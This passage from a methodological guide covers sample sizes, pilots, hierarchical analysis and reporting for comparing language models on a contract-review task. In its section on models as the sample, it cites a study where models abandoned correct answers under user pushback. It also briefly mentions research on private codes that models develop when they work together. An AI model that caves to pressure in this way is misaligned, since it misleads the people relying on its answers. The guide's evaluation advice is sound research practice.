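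The second round tests the remaining models on new contracts. If only A and B remain, this takes 620 contracts, which brings the total to 720 contracts and 1,640 answers. This saves a quarter of the contracts and more than half of the answers. If all four models remain, the first round only adds 100 contracts to the total.

The second round needs new contracts because of the winner's curse. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* explains that medical trials that stop early exaggerate a treatment's benefit for the same reason.

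New contracts also let the department test A against B at the usual 5% level, however many models it started with. The result supports a claim about A and B only. The department can report that C and D trailed by at least 10 points on 100 contracts.

Statisticians can also combine the data from both rounds if they set adjusted thresholds in advance. *A case for conducting business-to-business experiments with multi-arm multi-stage adaptive designs* simulated such designs with 150 to 3,000 participants and found that they had almost the same power as a fixed design, with a median difference of 0.003. A department without a statistician will find it simpler to use new contracts.

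### What a pilot is good for

Trying a few contracts before either round can show whether the test works. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five items to explore by hand. A tester who reads the answers can see whether a model has misread the instructions, refused the task or used a format that the grader wrongly rejects. A fault that spoils one answer in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten contracts, and a broken prompt usually spoils far more answers than that. The Network also recommends checking early results against published scores, because a provider may be running a degraded version of the model.

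A pilot also shows how long an employee takes to mark a contract and what each answer costs. Without any marking, it can also estimate the disagreement rate, which is the share of contracts where exactly one model is right. The department runs two models on 300 unmarked contracts and counts how often they give different notice periods. The disagreement rate can't be higher than that share, because the models must give different answers for only one to be right. It may be lower, because both can be wrong when their answers differ.

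When a pilot is small, planning on a pessimistic estimate is safer. The trial protocol *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* plans its main study using the cautious end of a one-sided 90% interval for quantities such as the standard deviation. By the same method, six disagreements in 30 contracts give an upper limit of 31% on the disagreement rate, which raises the number of contracts needed to compare one pair of models from 620 to about 960. With 20 disagreements in 100 contracts, the limit is 26% and the number needed is about 800.

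A pilot can also rule out candidates that are unlikely to be good enough. *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, another trial protocol, treats a full trial as probably not justified if the pilot's upper one-sided 80% confidence limit is below the smallest benefit that matters. Suppose the department already uses B and would switch only for a 5-point improvement. If C wins two of 30 contracts against B and loses four, the upper limit for C's lead is about 1 point, so the department drops C. If each model wins three, the limit is about 7 points, so the department keeps C. This rule will drop a model that is exactly 5 points better about one time in five, so it suits a department with several other candidates.

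The right size for a pilot depends on its purpose. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that the popular rule of 12 participants per group is based on how precisely a pilot can estimate the variance, not on its power to detect an effect.

### Why the gap in a pilot misleads

Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues against planning a main medical trial around the effect found in a pilot. Researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from data, but they have to choose the size of the effect they want to detect. A pilot gives some idea of the effect a trial may find, but it can't show how large an effect has to be to matter. In the department's test, the disagreement rate takes the place of the standard deviation, and the 5-point gap comes from the cost of errors rather than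 from the pilot.

The estimate is also likely to be too high if someone ran the main test because the pilot result was good. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* describes a case where the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations but an earlier small study found 1.34. A researcher who plans on 1.34 recruits 20 people and expects 80% power, but the real power is 19%. Similarly, if A leads B by 10 points in a pilot, the department might plan a test of 150 contracts, which would have only 28% power if the true gap is 5 points.

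Pilot studies are unreliable even for deciding whether to continue. Sim cites simulations in which researchers went ahead whenever the pilot's effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations. They went ahead with 19% of the treatments that had no effect and abandoned 19% of those whose true effect was 0.5 standard deviations.

Real trials show a similar pattern. In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024) compared 47 pilots with the larger trials that followed them, in fields such as smoking and alcohol use. They looked for features that can inflate a pilot's results, such as having an expert deliver a programme that less experienced staff will run later. Even where they found none, the effect was 51% to 67% smaller in the larger trial. Selection probably explains part of that drop, since pilots with disappointing results seldom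 lead to larger trials. In a model comparison, the equivalent of the expert might be an engineer who cleans up the scanned files before the pilot.

Some researchers still rely on effects estimated in pilots. The fluoride protocol uses the pilot's estimate to plan its main trial, provided the estimate passes the earlier checks. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey in which 21 of 26 pilot trials included significance tests, and reports proposals to relax the one-sided significance threshold to 20% or 25% for early evidence. A looser threshold makes sense for deciding which models to keep testing, but it doesn't make the estimated gap between them more accurate.

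Sim points out that researchers can often revise a sample size as they get better estimates of the standard deviation. The department could also do this, recalculating the disagreement rate after 300 contracts and adjusting the total number, as long as nobody looks at which model is ahead.

### When the models are the sample

A claim about a kind of model, for example that open models do worse than closed ones, generalizes to models that nobody tested. The sample for such a claim is the models tested, so adding more test items can't make up for testing too few models.

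*GlossoGen* (2026) studies the private codes that language models develop when they work together, and how well a newcomer copes with them. It reports a regression in which open-weight newcomers (models whose files anyone can download) were less successful than proprietary ones, with a p-value below 0.0001. But the only open model was Llama-3.3-70B, and the proprietary ones were Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The result is good evidence that Llama did worse than those three at this task, but weaker evidence that openness was the reason. If openness made no difference, the one open model would still have a one in four chance of coming last. Llama is also older than the others, which could explain the result equally well.

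Six models give only a little more information. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine, then told them their answers were wrong. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company. The reasoning models abandoned a correct answer in 17.3% of trials, and the non-reasoning models in 21.5%. Jittham's test, which treats the individual judgements as the sample, gives a p-value of 0.156. With the three pairs as the sample, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points lower for reasoning models to 16 points higher.

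The same data support a different claim better. All six models became less accurate under pressure, by 3.5 to 8.5 points. If pressure were equally likely to help or hurt a model, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Six models can therefore provide some evidence of an effect that appears in every model, even though they are too few to compare two kinds of model. (If models from one company tend to react alike, there are really only three independent cases, and the 3% becomes 25%.)

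Correlations across models need even more of them. Jittham found a correlation of −0.16 between how readily models believed reviews at the start and how often they gave in. With six models, the 95% interval runs from −0.86 to 0.75, so the data hardly restrict the answer. The number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is approximately:

n = [2.80 / artanh(r)]² + 3, where artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

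| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

When there is no true correlation, the standard error of a correlation measured across n models is about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.45 for six models. Dementaviciute and colleagues give 0.27 for their fifteen models, and cite advice to use at least ten when checking whether two benchmarks agree. Zhu kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with each of the others, to hold the standard error below about 0.1.

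Suppose a tester wants to compare two kinds of model, and accuracy varies among models of the same kind with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two averages then takes about 63 models of each kind, even if the tester knows every model's accuracy exactly. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. If there aren't 63 suitable models of each kind, the tester can name the models tested and limit the claim to them.

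### One statistical model for many models and tasks

A department with four models and 40 types of contract has 240 pairwise comparisons to make if it treats each type separately. A hierarchical model analyses all the results together. It describes the log-odds of a right answer as a sum:

Log-odds = overall level + model + task + model-by-task + item

Suppose the overall level is 1.4, which corresponds to 80% accuracy. Model A adds 0.3, leases subtract 0.5, and A's particular weakness on leases subtracts another 0.2. The total is 1.0, so A should get about 73% of leases of average difficulty right. The item term accounts for contracts that are hard for every model, as pairing does.

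The software estimates how much the model-by-task terms usually vary, then pulls uncertain ones towards zero. This is the shrinkage used earlier for A's accuracy on leases, which statisticians call partial pooling.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, software from the UK's AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models. They recommend it for tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and say that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. That protection depends on a good estimate of how much the language models truly vary, and four models are too few to provide one. For two language models, *HiBayES* reports differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, so its main advantage comes with more complicated data. Arawjo warns that hierarchical models are hard to fit to small samples. The AI Security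 Institute has also proposed a version that assesses LLM judges while comparing the models they grade.

The tester has to choose which terms to include in the analysis. *DEPART* (2026) covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It includes terms for each pairing of model, benchmark and language, such as a model's particular strength in one language. It has no term for all three together, because each combination had only one result and the analysis couldn't have separated a real effect from noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that this kind of analysis could change which ranking claims to believe in a comparison of six models, but its first attempt specified the item effects wrongly. The paper begins with one overall test of whether any of the models differ. A significant result doesn't show which ones differ,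 so the tester still has to compare pairs.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) shows how to use a simpler version when one model is the baseline. Several models answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers, and the analysis had a term for each model, question and paper. Dunnett's test, which corrects for comparing several options with one baseline, found no significant difference between four of the models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This doesn't show that the four are as good as Gemini, which would take intervals narrow enough to rule out any gap that matters. The analysis also describes the models' answers, not whether they were correct, so two models that said yes equally often would look the same even if they said it about different papers.

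*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that combining benchmarks made model rankings much more stable, but that rankings remained uncertain on benchmarks that separate models poorly. It recommends using several good, independently built benchmarks rather than a larger number of noisy tasks.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide covers setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is voluntary and addresses companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

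A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because they include question-sampling noise. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The department needs generalized accuracy, because it will use the model on other contracts. On three benchmarks, hierarchical statistical models gave similar estimates to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. According to Arawjo, the report also cautions that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any method of this type.

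The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, recommends that evaluators calculate the number of items from the statistical power they need, run each item several times where the budget allows, report standard errors or intervals, and check LLM judges against human marks. It is for people who run existing tests, and does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

The guide's advice on splitting the data doesn't suit small tests. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With 30 contracts, that would leave six to nine for the comparison. A footnote adds that the absolute number usually matters more than the percentage. The guide also doesn't settle what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Arawjo complains more broadly that official calls for confidence intervals often don't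 specify a method, and that more specific advice tends to assume a large benchmark.

An organization with good private test data may be able to have NIST run the comparison. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, in which experts contribute test sets that model developers can't see. NIST runs leading models on these test sets and gives the contributors the comparative results.

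### With only thirty contracts

If the department can mark only thirty contracts, it should still draw them at random, fix the prompt and marking rules, and run all four models on each. It shouldn't hold any back, for the reasons given earlier. If it has plenty of contracts but can mark only a few, it can run the models on 75 to 100 and mark the thirty or so on which the models disagree. That gives a better comparison but no direct estimate of accuracy.

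Suppose that A gets 26 of thirty random contracts right, B 22, C 21 and D 15. A alone is right on 12 contracts and D alone on one, so the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.003, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold for six comparisons. The department can say that A is more accurate than D on contracts of this kind, with this prompt. Against B, A wins five contracts and loses one, which settles nothing. A suitable report would be:

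"We tested four models once each on 30 contracts drawn at random from this year's archive, using one prompt. A found the right notice period in 26, B in 22, C in 21 and D in 15. We ruled out D and chose A. Allowing for the six pairwise comparisons, A could be anywhere from 10 percentage points worse than B to 35 points better. A's score may be several points too high because we chose the highest of four. We did not test other tasks."

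The wording matters most where the test was inconclusive. The department can say that "A scored higher than B on these 30 contracts", but the data don't support "A outperforms B". If it reports "We found no significant difference between A and B", it should add that a test of this size can't reliably detect gaps of less than about 20 points, because readers may otherwise conclude that the models are equally good. If B is much cheaper or already in use, the department can choose it for that reason and say so.
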